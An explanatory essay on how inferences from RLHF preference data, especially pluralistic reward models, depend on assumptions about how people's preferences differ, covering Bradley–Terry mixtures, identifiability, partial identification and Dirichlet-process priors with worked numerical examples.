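# How much inferences about human values depend on assumptions about how people's preferences differ

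## What does a pluralistic reward model assume about how people differ?

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores how good an answer is, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score for everybody. A pluralistic reward model instead represents the preferences of several people or groups, because people want different things from a chatbot and an average may suit few of them. Choices alone do not show what those different preferences are, so whoever builds the model has to assume something about how people differ. Only some conclusions about what people value stay the same when that assumption changes.

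Suppose two annotators compare a formal and a casual answer to the same question, and one prefers the formal answer while the other prefers the casual one. They may have different tastes, in which case a good assistant would talk to them differently. Or they may have the same taste, and one of them was tired, misread something or clicked at random. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement that comes from personal beliefs "signal" and disagreement that comes from error "noise". Developers want to keep the signal and average out the noise, so if they confuse the two, they will handle the disagreement wrongly. If the annotators' tastes really do differ and developers fit one shared reward, the two answers get nearly equal scores and neither person gets what they want. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases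 for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates this with the same formal-or-casual example.

Careless answers are common enough to take seriously. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, for cases where one person had rated identical content more than once. One annotator had rated the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, which is hard to explain by that person's values.

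Recruiting more annotators does not reveal how their preferences differ if each person makes only one anonymous choice. Suppose half of a huge crowd picks the formal answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that this split could come from a crowd in which everyone wavers, two camps with firm preferences, or people with no preference who had to choose.

### One reward, then several

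Most reward models start from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person chooses answer a over answer b as

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If answer a's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73; if it is higher by 2, about 0.88; and if it is higher by 3, about 0.95. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons, as the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes.

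The formula also assumes a noise level. In full, the probability is σ(β(r(a) − r(b))), where β measures how closely a person's choices follow their rewards. A person with a very large β nearly always picks the answer they value more, while a person with a β of zero picks at random. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves every probability unchanged, so we cannot tell from choices whether someone cares a lot and answers carelessly or cares a little and answers carefully. Practitioners usually avoid this problem by setting β to 1. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β instead requires calibration against a known reward function.

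Fixing β does no harm if everyone has the same noise level, because it only changes the units of the rewards. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that the usual constant β assumes annotators are equally reliable. If their reliability varies, a fixed β will make a careless annotator look like someone with weak preferences.

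A mixture model extends the formula to a population that contains several groups:

P(a over b) = Σ_k w_k σ(r_k(a) − r_k(b)).

In the formula, k indexes the groups, from 1 to K. Each group has its own reward function r_k and makes up a share w_k of the population, so the shares add up to 1. A randomly drawn person belongs to group k with probability w_k and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with that group's rewards. The data don't include group membership, so the analyst has to infer it. Most of the information for that inference comes from people who answer several questions, since all of one person's answers come from the same group.

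Some reward models for chatbots, including PAL and MiCRo, use groups of roughly this kind, partly for a mathematical reason. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that if the population is a mixture, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no richer reward function can remove.

### Number, sizes and spread

Three assumptions sit inside the mixture formula: how many groups there are, how large they are, and how widely preferences vary between and within them. The trouble is that they can stand in for one another. Suppose 70% of a large pool of annotators choose the formal answer, each of them answering once. Each of these invented populations would produce that figure:

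| Population | Group shares | Chance of choosing the formal answer | Reward lead of the formal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Two opposed groups | 75% and 25% | 90% and 10% | 2.2 and −2.2 |
| A firm group and a lukewarm one | 60% and 40% | 90% and 40% | 2.2 and −0.4 |

The number of groups is K, the upper limit of the sum. In many systems the developer picks it by hand before training.

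The weights w_k are the sizes of the groups. Analysts who estimate them usually begin with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible ways of dividing a whole into shares. *CliPS* (Malsiner-Walli, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Grün, 2026), a paper on mixture models in general, explains that the symmetric form has a single setting. A setting of 1 makes every division of the population equally likely in advance, while a setting near 0 favours divisions in which some groups are almost empty. Other builders give every group equal weight by convention. The number of groups then also affects how much each viewpoint counts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) warns that splitting one viewpoint into two can raise its influence although nobody has changed their mind. For example, if one of two equal groups is split and the resulting three groups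 are weighted equally, the members of the split group count for two thirds of the total instead of half.

The formula represents differences between groups as distances between the reward functions r_k. As written, it allows no differences within a group, so everybody in group k has exactly the reward function r_k and any variation among them is treated as noise. This strong assumption is easy to miss. Suppose the members of a group give the formal answer an average lead of 2.2, and individual leads are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 2. The group will choose the formal answer about 80% of the time, whereas a uniform group would choose it 90% of the time. An analyst who ignores the variation will infer a shared lead of only 1.4 from the 80%, and so mistake a varied group with a strong average preference for a uniform group with a milder one.

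### Priors, and groups that nobody in the sample belongs to

A prior is the set of probabilities an analyst gives to the hypotheses before taking the data into account, and the posterior is the set of probabilities afterwards. A component is a group in the model of the population, whether or not anyone in the sample belongs to it. A cluster is a component with at least one member in the sample.

An analyst is certain that some people want formal answers and others want casual ones, but is unsure whether a third group, 5% of the population, wants only bullet points. The analyst's prior gives a 50% probability to two components and 50% to three. The analyst recruits ten annotators and, for simplicity, can identify each one's type without error. None of them wants bullet points. If the third component exists, a sample of ten will miss it with probability 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.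 The sample therefore contains two clusters, but the posterior probability that the population contains three components has only fallen from 50% to 37%.

A colleague who started out 90% sure that the bullet-point group exists would still be 84% sure after the same ten annotators. After a hundred annotators with no bullet-point enthusiasts among them, the two would be 0.6% and 5% sure. Their different priors would hardly matter by then, though they mattered a great deal after ten annotators.

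A third analyst sets K to 3 before starting. This too is a prior, one that puts all its weight on three components. Bayes' rule, which turns a prior into a posterior, multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well that hypothesis predicts the data, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. Even with data from a million annotators, the posterior for three components would still be 100%. Fixing β at 1 or the within-group spread at 0 also sets a prior that no amount of data can revise, though people reading a training script would not call these settings priors.

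An analyst can also leave K unfixed. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) distinguishes mixtures with a fixed K from two alternatives. In mixtures of finite mixtures, K is finite but unknown and has its own prior. Other mixtures, such as the well-known Dirichlet-process mixture, have infinitely many components, so the analyst counts clusters instead of components. Counting clusters may be better anyway because, as the ten annotators above illustrate, a dataset usually holds little information about the number of groups in the population and rather more about the number in the sample. *How many data clusters are in the Galaxy data set?* (2021) makes this point, following earlier work by Peter McCullagh and Jie Yang.

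### People without groups

Preference heterogeneity, the differences between people in what they prefer, can be represented by a continuous distribution instead of a mixture. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes people as draws from an unknown population, each with their own set of reward parameters. People might then lie anywhere along a scale from very casual to very formal, with no gaps separating them into groups. The analyst no longer has to assume a number of groups, but has to make assumptions about the shape and width of the distribution instead. If preferences do vary continuously and the analyst fits a mixture with the number of groups, K, set to 2, the fit will still return two groups. Wu and Bodhwani caution more generally that a component that predicts comparisons accurately need not correspond to any stable value, community or social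 group.

The third approach gives every person a reward function of their own, but builds all of them from shared parts. *LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) both work this way. The system learns a handful of basic scoring functions s_1, s_2 and so on from everybody's choices (one might end up tracking formality, another length), and person u's reward is a weighted sum of them:

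r_u(a) = c_u1 s_1(a) + c_u2 s_2(a) + …

A newcomer needs only a new set of weights c, which can be estimated from a few comparisons. The approach doesn't assign people to groups, but the developer still has to choose the number of shared parts, and any limit on the weights is an assumption about how people's tastes are spread. LoRe requires each person's weights to be positive or zero and to add up to 1, so with a single shared part, everyone must have the same tastes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this restriction on an artificial population of 60 personas, many with opposed tastes. With one shared part, LoRe predicted choices at chance level, 51%. The paper's own method, which allows negative weights so that one person can dislike what another likes, reached 89%.

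Eldagla and colleagues then tested their method on data from real people. The method splits each person's weights into a population average and a personal deviation, with a penalty that keeps the deviations small, much like a prior on how far individuals stray from the average. On a sample of 200 users from Community Alignment, a large five-country preference dataset, deleting every personal deviation changed prediction accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Removing the penalty made no difference either, so the result does not depend on that particular assumption about spread. The 200 users may still have wanted different things, because, as Eldagla and colleagues note, a null result on real data may mean either that personal differences are absent or that the method failed to find them. When they planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to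 83%, so the method is unlikely to miss a strong difference of that kind, though it could have missed weaker differences or differences of another form.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes less about how people differ. It lets each person have any reward function within fixed bounds, unrelated to anyone else's, and examines what is needed to rank chatbots by their average reward across people. It still assumes that β is known. It also requires people to repeat comparisons, because one comparison per person can fail to reveal the ranking however many people take part. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average reward between two chatbots. But people seldom provide repeats on their own. By January 2024, LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare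 chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and nothing ensured that a user's votes concerned the same pair of chatbots on the same task.

### Three senses of "fragile"

If changing one of these assumptions changes the result, people tend to call the result fragile, but that word covers three situations that call for different responses.

Sometimes only a different kind of data can determine the answer, as with the table of populations. Adding a million annotators who each answer once would estimate the 70% more precisely but would not show which row is correct, whereas asking the same people again would. If they answer afresh rather than from memory, 58% of annotators will repeat their choice in the single-group population, 82% in the one with two opposed groups, and 70% in the one with a firm and a lukewarm group. Saravanan and colleagues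 prove the general result that the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves measures the lasting part of the disagreement. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, give another example. They infer how a user weighs several qualities of an answer, such as accuracy and brevity. Comparisons carry no direct information about trade-offs that the compared pairs never vary, so if every pair differs only in tone, even a thousand choices provide no direct information about how the user weighs accuracy.

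In other cases the data could determine the answer, but there isn't enough of it. This was true of the bullet-point group, where the two analysts were far apart with ten annotators and close together with a hundred. How much data is enough depends on how fine a distinction the analyst needs. Saravanan and colleagues score lasting disagreement from 0 to 1 and assume a developer will personalise answers if the score passes some threshold. For a single question and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 15,000 repeated answers if the true score is 0.1 from the threshold and about 4,000 if it is 0.2 away, since halving the distance quadruples the sample needed. The formula covers the worst case, so the number needed in practice is probably far smaller. In their simulations, a few dozen repeats per question worked well.

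Sometimes the estimate changes but the decision doesn't. On the same scale, the population with two opposed groups scores 0.48 and the one with a firm and a lukewarm group scores 0.24. Despite that large difference, a developer who used the simulations' threshold of 0.15 would personalise in both cases. The same can happen with real ratings. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The choice of which annotators to trust therefore matters a good deal to anyone who needs the average rating. If only the majority verdict is needed, the choice matters just for the prompts where the verdict flips, though 18.6% is still a lot if those prompts are the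 dangerous ones.

Fragility in this last sense depends on what a developer is deciding. A developer who must ship one default style and goes by the majority can ignore the table of populations, because the formal answer wins in every row. But a developer deciding whether to let users choose their own style needs to know whether the single-group row describes the real population, which can't be determined from the 70% figure.

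## What can preference data reveal about disagreement, however much is collected?

A kind of data identifies a quantity if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. We can check this without collecting any data, by looking for two populations that differ in the quantity but would produce every possible dataset with the same probability. If such a pair exists, more data of that kind won't tell us which of the two we have. Data in which each annotator answers only once doesn't identify the number of groups, as the three populations behind the 70% figure showed. It doesn't identify the average reward of an answer across people either, and developers often care more about that average.

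Suppose answer A wins 60% of anonymous comparisons with answer B. A single group in which everybody has a reward gap of +0.405 in A's favour fits this figure, because σ(0.405) = 0.60. Two groups fit it equally well if 82% of people have a gap of +1 and the other 18% have a gap of −5.8:

0.82 × σ(1) + 0.18 × σ(−5.8) = 0.82 × 0.731 + 0.18 × 0.003 = 0.60.

The average gap in the second population is 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 5.8, or about −0.22. So A has the higher average reward in one population and B in the other, although the data are the same.

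The sign can reverse because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. Someone with a gap of −5.8 already picks B 99.7% of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change their choices. If the minority's gap were −58 instead, changing the group sizes by less than a tenth of a percentage point would keep the win rate at 60%, but the average gap would fall to about −9.6. The 60% figure therefore puts no limit on how negative the average gap can be.

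An analyst can recover the sign of the average gap by assuming a limit on how strongly anyone prefers either answer. If nobody's gap exceeds 3 in either direction, the average must lie between 0.22 and 0.95, so A comes out ahead. A cap of 4.5 is too loose to determine the sign. Someone with a gap of 3 picks their favourite 95% of the time, and someone with a gap of 4.5 picks it 99% of the time, so the conclusion depends on a fine judgement about how consistently people with the strongest preferences choose.

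The gap of −5.8 also depends on the assumption that the noise level, β, is 1 for everybody. A minority with a gap of −1 that answers very carefully, with a β of 5.8, would make exactly the same choices. The average gap would then be 0.82 − 0.18 = +0.64.

### Why the prior never washes out

In the bullet-point example, two analysts with different priors nearly agreed after a hundred annotators, but here more anonymous data doesn't bring analysts closer together. Say one analyst gives a 50% probability to each of the two populations that could produce the 60% figure, while a colleague gives 20% to the single group and 80% to the two groups. Any anonymous dataset is equally likely under both populations, so Bayes' rule leaves both analysts' probabilities unchanged. After a million comparisons, the analyst still expects an average gap of +0.09 and the colleague −0.10, so they recommend different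 answers.

Economists have studied this situation in general, because their data often narrow a quantity down to a range without determining it. They call such a quantity partially identified or set-identified. Let φ stand for whatever the probabilities of the data depend on (here, A's win rate) and θ for the quantity of interest (here, the average gap). As *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) explains, the prior then splits into a prior for φ and a conditional prior for θ given φ. Once we know φ, the data D carry no further information about θ, so Bayes' rule gives

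p(θ, φ | D) = p(φ | D) × p(θ | φ).

The first factor narrows as data accumulate, but the second stays the same because it is part of the prior and does not depend on D. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, derive the posterior's large-sample form when φ consists of finitely many numbers. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes the limit found in this line of work as a normal distribution for φ multiplied by the conditional prior for θ. Kitagawa, in *Inference and decision for set identified parameters*, calls the prior for φ revisable and the conditional prior for θ unrevisable.

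Data can still exclude some values of θ. If A won 95% of comparisons, half the population could not firmly prefer B. The values that remain possible form the identified set, and with enough data the posterior concentrates on it. But the prior can shape the posterior inside the set even with unlimited data, as *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) notes.

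This makes the usual summaries of a posterior misleading. The width of a posterior normally shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) cites an example from Moon and Schorfheide in which the posterior instead converges to a uniform distribution over an interval that never shrinks. A 95% credible interval would then leave out 5% of the possible values, even though they fit the data as well as the rest. Someone who saw only the interval in a results table could not tell that the prior had excluded them.

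Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, replace the single prior with a class of priors, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the part of it that data can't revise. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) uses a related method for choice data, drawing choice probabilities from their posterior and computing the identified set for each draw. These methods make the dependence on the prior visible, but they can't supply the missing information. In the 60% example, the identified set for the average gap is the entire number line unless the analyst assumes a limit on how strong preferences can be.

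### What a forced choice hides

The 60% example assumes that everybody prefers one of the two answers. Saravanan, Salla and Kota drop that assumption, along with the Bradley–Terry formula. In their model each person has a stable type z, which covers anything lasting about them. A person's underlying response to a question is +1 if they prefer A, −1 if they prefer B and 0 if they have no strict preference, perhaps because the answers seem tied or impossible to compare. Let m(z) be the average response of someone of type z, and a(z) the probability that this person's response is 0. For each question, Saravanan and colleagues define three quantities:

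- The average direction, μ, is the mean of m(z) across people. It runs from −1 to 1.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m(z) between people. One person's wavering doesn't add to it.
- The non-binary mass, written here as η, is the mean of a(z), the share of responses that express no strict preference.

In the model, people with a response of 0 flip a fair coin when the interface forces a choice. A's win rate is then (1 + μ)/2, so a win rate of 60% means that μ is 0.2. τ and η don't appear in the formula. The two populations in the 60% example share this μ, even though their average reward gaps have opposite signs. This is possible because each person contributes between −1 and 1 to μ, while a reward gap can be arbitrarily large. Anonymous choices can therefore show which answer would win a vote without showing which has the higher average reward.

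Saravanan and colleagues then work out exactly which combinations of τ and η are compatible with a given μ:

η ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − η − μ².

The limits follow from the fact that |m(z)| can't exceed 1 − a(z). For example, somebody who has no preference 30% of the time can lean towards an answer by at most 0.7. Averaging this bound across people gives the first limit. Since m(z)² is never larger than |m(z)|, the average of m(z)² can't exceed 1 − η. That average equals τ + μ², which gives the second limit.

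Every point inside the limits corresponds to some possible population. With a win rate of 60%, everybody might lean slightly towards A, in which case τ and η are both 0. Or 60% of people might always choose A and 40% always B, which gives the largest possible τ, 0.96. Or 20% might firmly prefer A while the other 80% have no preference and split evenly when forced to choose, in which case η is 0.8 and τ is 0.16.

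The contrast is clearest when the split is even (μ = 0). The table shows three extreme populations and what two other kinds of question would reveal about each.

| Population behind a 50/50 split | τ | η | People who repeat their choice when asked again | People who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody wavers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with firm preferences | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
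| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

A developer should average out the noise in the first population, personalise answers in the second, and ask for more information or hold back in the third. But Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test based only on anonymous forced choices must be wrong at least half the time in one of two populations with the same μ, so no such test can guarantee a lower error rate than a coin toss.

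Repeated questions identify τ, because it equals the covariance between two answers by the same person. They can't separate people who waver from people with no preference, because in both groups the second answer is unrelated to the first. An option to abstain identifies η directly but can't separate wavering from firm disagreement. Identifying all three quantities requires both methods. The sample size that guarantees the right decision is 16 times smaller for abstention answers than for pairs of repeated answers.

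These results assume that a person's two answers are independent once we know the person's type, so annotators who remember their first answer and stick to it will inflate τ. They also assume that people with no preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. Suppose 40% of people have no preference and pick A three times out of four because it comes first on the screen, while everyone else splits evenly. A wins 60% of comparisons even though μ is 0. τ also measures any lasting difference between people, including different readings of the instructions, so a high τ does not establish that their values differ.

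Saravanan and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data generated from the constructions in their proofs. They simulated three types of question with matching win rates: one with low τ and low η, one with a τ of 0.35, and one with an η of 0.35. Forced choices alone classified the questions at close to chance level. Adding repeats identified the questions with high τ, and adding abstention identified those with high η, but only adding both reliably identified all three types. The results confirm that the algebra works with finite samples, but they can't show whether real annotators answer independently when asked twice, or abstain when they have no preference.

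### The average reward and its spread

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that the problem with the average reward is general. They consider a chatbot that must serve everybody with a single way of answering, with the average reward across users as its target. If there are at least two possible answers and two types of user, and choice probabilities vary continuously with reward gaps, then no method can reliably learn from anonymous choices even how the answers rank by average reward. Other researchers had already proved versions of this for users who always choose their favourite and for users who follow the Bradley–Terry model.

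A developer might hope to correct for the differences between people. Write Δ̄ for the average gap and V for the variance of the gap across people. If the gaps don't spread too widely, A's win rate is approximately

σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) V,

where σ″ measures how sharply the logistic curve bends. Anyone who knew V could solve this for Δ̄. But each pair of answers supplies one win rate, and the formula has two unknowns. Shirali and colleagues prove that V is out of reach as well, at least for M-estimators, the methods that fit a model by minimising an average loss over data points. Most practical training methods belong to this class. No M-estimator converges on V as anonymous data accumulate.

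Two answers from each person make it possible to measure how much people differ. Let J₁ be the probability that a random person picks A both times, and J₂ the probability that they pick A and then B. The sum J₁ + J₂ is A's ordinary win rate, and J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance between people in their probability of choosing A, which is a quarter of Saravanan and colleagues' τ. Shirali and colleagues convert this variance into a variance of rewards by dividing it by the square of the logistic curve's slope at Δ̄.

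The conversion treats the curve as a straight line across the range of people's gaps, which is a poor approximation when some preferences are extreme. In the population with gaps of +1 and −5.8, the true variance is 6.8, but the formula gives only 1.3. Repeated answers would easily distinguish this population from the single group, because 68% of people in this population would repeat their choice, compared with 52% in the single group. But they would barely help determine whether the minority's gap is −5.8 or −58, because the repeat rate differs by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Repeated answers can therefore show that people differ persistently, but the estimate of the average reward still depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

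Much richer data does reveal the average for Bradley–Terry users. Suppose a developer already knows the user types, the types are equally common, and one user of each type judges every pair. The odds of all of them choosing A versus all choosing B are e raised to the sum of their gaps. For two types with gaps of +1 and −5.8, both users choose A about 0.2% of the time and both choose B about 27% of the time. The logarithm of that ratio is −4.8, the correct sum. The method discards every comparison on which the types disagree, here nearly three quarters of them. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the chatbot directly on such data, without separate reward models, must also discard these comparisons to converge on the right answer.

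The impossibility theorems only rule out guarantees, so an ordinary reward model may still do well on a particular population. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a standard dataset of chatbot conversations with the choices of three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. A reward model trained on anonymous labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. The researchers could measure this modest improvement only because they had written the users' rewards themselves, so developers with anonymous human data cannot check their models this way.

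### Two options or three

Changing the question is another way to get more information from each person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask when choices identify the whole distribution of tastes in a population. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as relevance and style, that people differ only in their weights, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula or its extension to several options.

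If each person makes only one choice between two answers, the data cannot identify the distribution of weights, even with infinitely many people. For example, if half the population has some set of weights and the other half has the exact opposite, the two halves' probabilities of choosing a given answer add up to 1, so each answer in every pair wins 50% of the time. This holds whatever the weights are, so mild opposition, strong opposition and indifference all produce the same data.

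Asking each person to name a favourite among three answers, rather than two, can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose a casual, a neutral and a formal answer have formality scores of −1, 0 and 1. If nobody cares about formality, each answer is the favourite of a third of the people. If half the people have a weight of +3 on formality and half have −3, the neutral answer's share drops to 5% and the other two get about 48% each. Comparing the answers two at a time would not show this difference, because every pair splits 50/50 in both populations.

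The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from earlier work in econometrics by Jeremy Fox and co-authors, requires infinitely many people and at least one choice per person from a set of three or more options. It also has three further conditions:

- Extreme weights must be rare enough for the moments of the distribution (its mean, variance and so on) to determine it. Normal and uniform distributions qualify.
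- The features of the answers must vary freely in every direction around zero.
- People's weights must be independent of the prompts and answers they see.

The last condition holds if a developer assigns prompts at random. It will probably fail on a site where visitors write their own prompts, since people who want different things tend to ask about different things.

Choices between two answers can also reveal the weight a person gives each feature, if the person makes many such choices. Chidambaram and colleagues show that these weights follow from the person's choice probabilities on a sufficiently diverse set of pairs. There must be at least as many pairs as features, and no feature or combination of features may stay constant across all the pairs. One choice per pair doesn't reveal those probabilities, so in practice each person must make far more choices than there are features. Reward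 models for chatbots can have thousands of features, so this is unrealistic without further simplification.

To test the benefit of a third option, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user make one choice. They then trained a set of language models to serve the different personalities. When users chose among three options instead of two, the best model's accuracy for the opposed personalities rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on a large dataset with the true personality labels reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposed pair. The third option therefore helped, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the models trained with labels remained. Identification guarantees the right answer only with unlimited data and a method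 that can find it.

The three-option result also relies heavily on the choice formula. In the formality example, we infer a divided population from the neutral answer's low share. If people avoid the neutral answer because it is dull, and dullness isn't among the features, we would infer a division that doesn't exist.

### When the assumed form supplies the answer

Some theorems seem to contradict this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, study a mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups using only anonymous comparisons between two items. They prove that with at least five items, the win rates determine both groups' rewards and sizes for almost every possible population, leaving open only which group is called the first.

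At least five items are needed to distinguish two groups from pairwise choices, because with fewer there are more unknowns than equations. Only differences in reward affect choices, so with n items each group has n − 1 unknown rewards. The first group's share is one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. The data provide one win rate for each pair of items, so four items give 6 win rates for 7 unknowns, while five give 10 for 9. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues turned the problem into a system of polynomial equations and used algebraic geometry to show that a single well-chosen case could settle almost all the others. They checked that case by computer and extended the result to more than five items by induction. If people instead choose their favourite from sets of three, four items are enough.

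The theorem depends on the Bradley–Terry formula, under which four reward differences determine all ten of a group's choice probabilities. Without that restriction, each of the two groups could have any probability on each of the ten pairs. The 10 win rates would then have to determine 21 unknowns, including one group's share. More items wouldn't help, because each new pair would add one equation and two unknowns.

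The assumption of exactly two groups matters just as much. The logistic curve is symmetric around 50%, so people with exactly opposite tastes cancel out in every comparison. Imagine a population in which 80% of people like formal answers, 10% mildly prefer short answers and 10% mildly prefer long ones, to the same degree. If both of these mild preferences became equally extreme, no win rate on any pair would change. A two-group model can't represent either version of this population, so this ambiguity doesn't arise. If we allow tastes to follow any continuous distribution, we can nearly always change opposed tastes in this way without changing the win rates, so the failure that Chidambaram and colleagues describe becomes the normal case.

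The theorem also has exceptions, hence its "almost every", and Zhang and colleagues give an example. In one population, half the people like both of two items and the other half dislike both. In another, half like the first item and dislike the second, while the other half feel the opposite. Everybody is neutral about the remaining items, and every pair splits 50/50 in both populations. Zhang and colleagues regard such cases as special enough to assume away. In a strict mathematical sense they are, because if we drew the two groups' rewards and sizes at random from a continuous range, the probability of hitting an exception would be zero.

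But evenly matched, opposed groups are exactly what a pluralistic reward model is supposed to detect, and populations close to the exceptions are nearly as hard to separate into their groups. Suppose 51% of people have a gap of +3 on some pair and 49% have a gap of −3. The first answer wins 50.9% of the time, and it would take roughly 12,000 comparisons of that pair just to establish that its win rate isn't 50%. Identifying the two groups would take many more. The theorem gives no sample sizes, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a realistic amount of data would suffice.

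An experiment by Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, illustrates how assuming a form can help and where it falls short. They simulated two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee, and recorded which of two temperatures a randomly chosen annotator preferred, but not which annotator had answered. A model that assumed a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them wanted. A model that assumed two annotators separated their tastes from the same data. The same approach failed when they tried it on a language model, with one simulated annotator who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones. Even in the coffee example, they had to give the model the correct number of annotators in advance.

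## How does a Dirichlet-process prior decide how many groups to expect?

Unlike the researchers in the coffee example, someone building a pluralistic reward model seldom knows the right number of groups in advance. A Dirichlet-process mixture is appealing because it has infinitely many components, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a number. The analyst infers the number of clusters from the data, and it can grow as more people take part. Giordano, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics*, consider such growth realistic in many settings, such as biology, where researchers keep finding new species as they examine more organisms. A developer who recruits annotators from more countries might similarly keep finding new tastes.

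But the analyst still supplies a prior, which implies an expected number of clusters. This expected number depends only on the number of people and the concentration parameter, α.

### Seating people one at a time

Statisticians often explain the prior as a seating rule and call it the Chinese restaurant process. People enter a restaurant one by one, and everyone at the same table belongs to the same cluster. The first person takes an empty table. After that, person i

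- joins an existing cluster of c people with probability c / (α + i − 1), or
- starts a new cluster with probability α / (α + i − 1).

So α acts like a count of imaginary people sitting at the next empty table. If α is 1, the second person joins the first with probability 1/2. If they sit together, the third joins them with probability 2/3 and starts a new cluster with probability 1/3.

The order in which people arrive doesn't affect the probability of a grouping. When α is 1, the probability that people 1 and 2 share a cluster while person 3 is alone is 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6. The probability that people 1 and 3 share a cluster while person 2 is alone is also 1/6. The rule is a convenient way to assign a probability to every possible grouping.

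So far, the seating probabilities don't depend on anyone's answers. *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) describes a common way to add them. An algorithm repeatedly removes one person from their cluster and reseats them, multiplying each seating probability by how well that cluster predicts the person's answers. Suppose 900 people choose formal answers 90% of the time and 100 people choose them 10% of the time. If a newcomer picks one casual answer, they are equally likely to belong to either group, because the answer is 9 times as likely from the smaller group but the larger group has 9 times as many people. If they pick one formal answer instead, the odds are 81 to 1 that they belong to the larger group. This reasoning is sound if the group sizes are right, but it means that people with minority tastes must answer more questions before the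 model can place them in the right group.

### Breaking a stick

The same prior has a second description, which gives the groups' shares of the whole population. Take a stick of length 1, break off a random fraction v_1 and let that piece be the first group's share. Then break off a fraction v_2 of what remains, and continue forever. Group k's share is

w_k = v_k × (1 − v_1) × … × (1 − v_(k−1)).

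Each fraction comes from a Beta(1, α) distribution, which has a mean of 1/(1 + α). When α is 1, the first three pieces average 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the population. They average 91%, 8% and 0.8% when α is 0.1, and 17%, 14% and 12% when α is 5.

Statisticians chose the beta distribution because it makes the mathematics easy. Giordano and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone defending this exact choice as a description of their own beliefs.

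The length of the first piece has the same distribution as the share of the population in a randomly chosen person's group. The probability that it exceeds one half is 0.5^α, which is 93% when α is 0.1, 50% when α is 1 and 3% when α is 5.

### The expected number of clusters

Every cluster has exactly one founder, so we can count clusters by counting founders. Person i is a founder with probability α/(α + i − 1), whatever the earlier people did. Adding up these probabilities for n people gives the expected number of clusters:

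E(clusters) = Σ α / (α + i − 1), for i from 1 to n.
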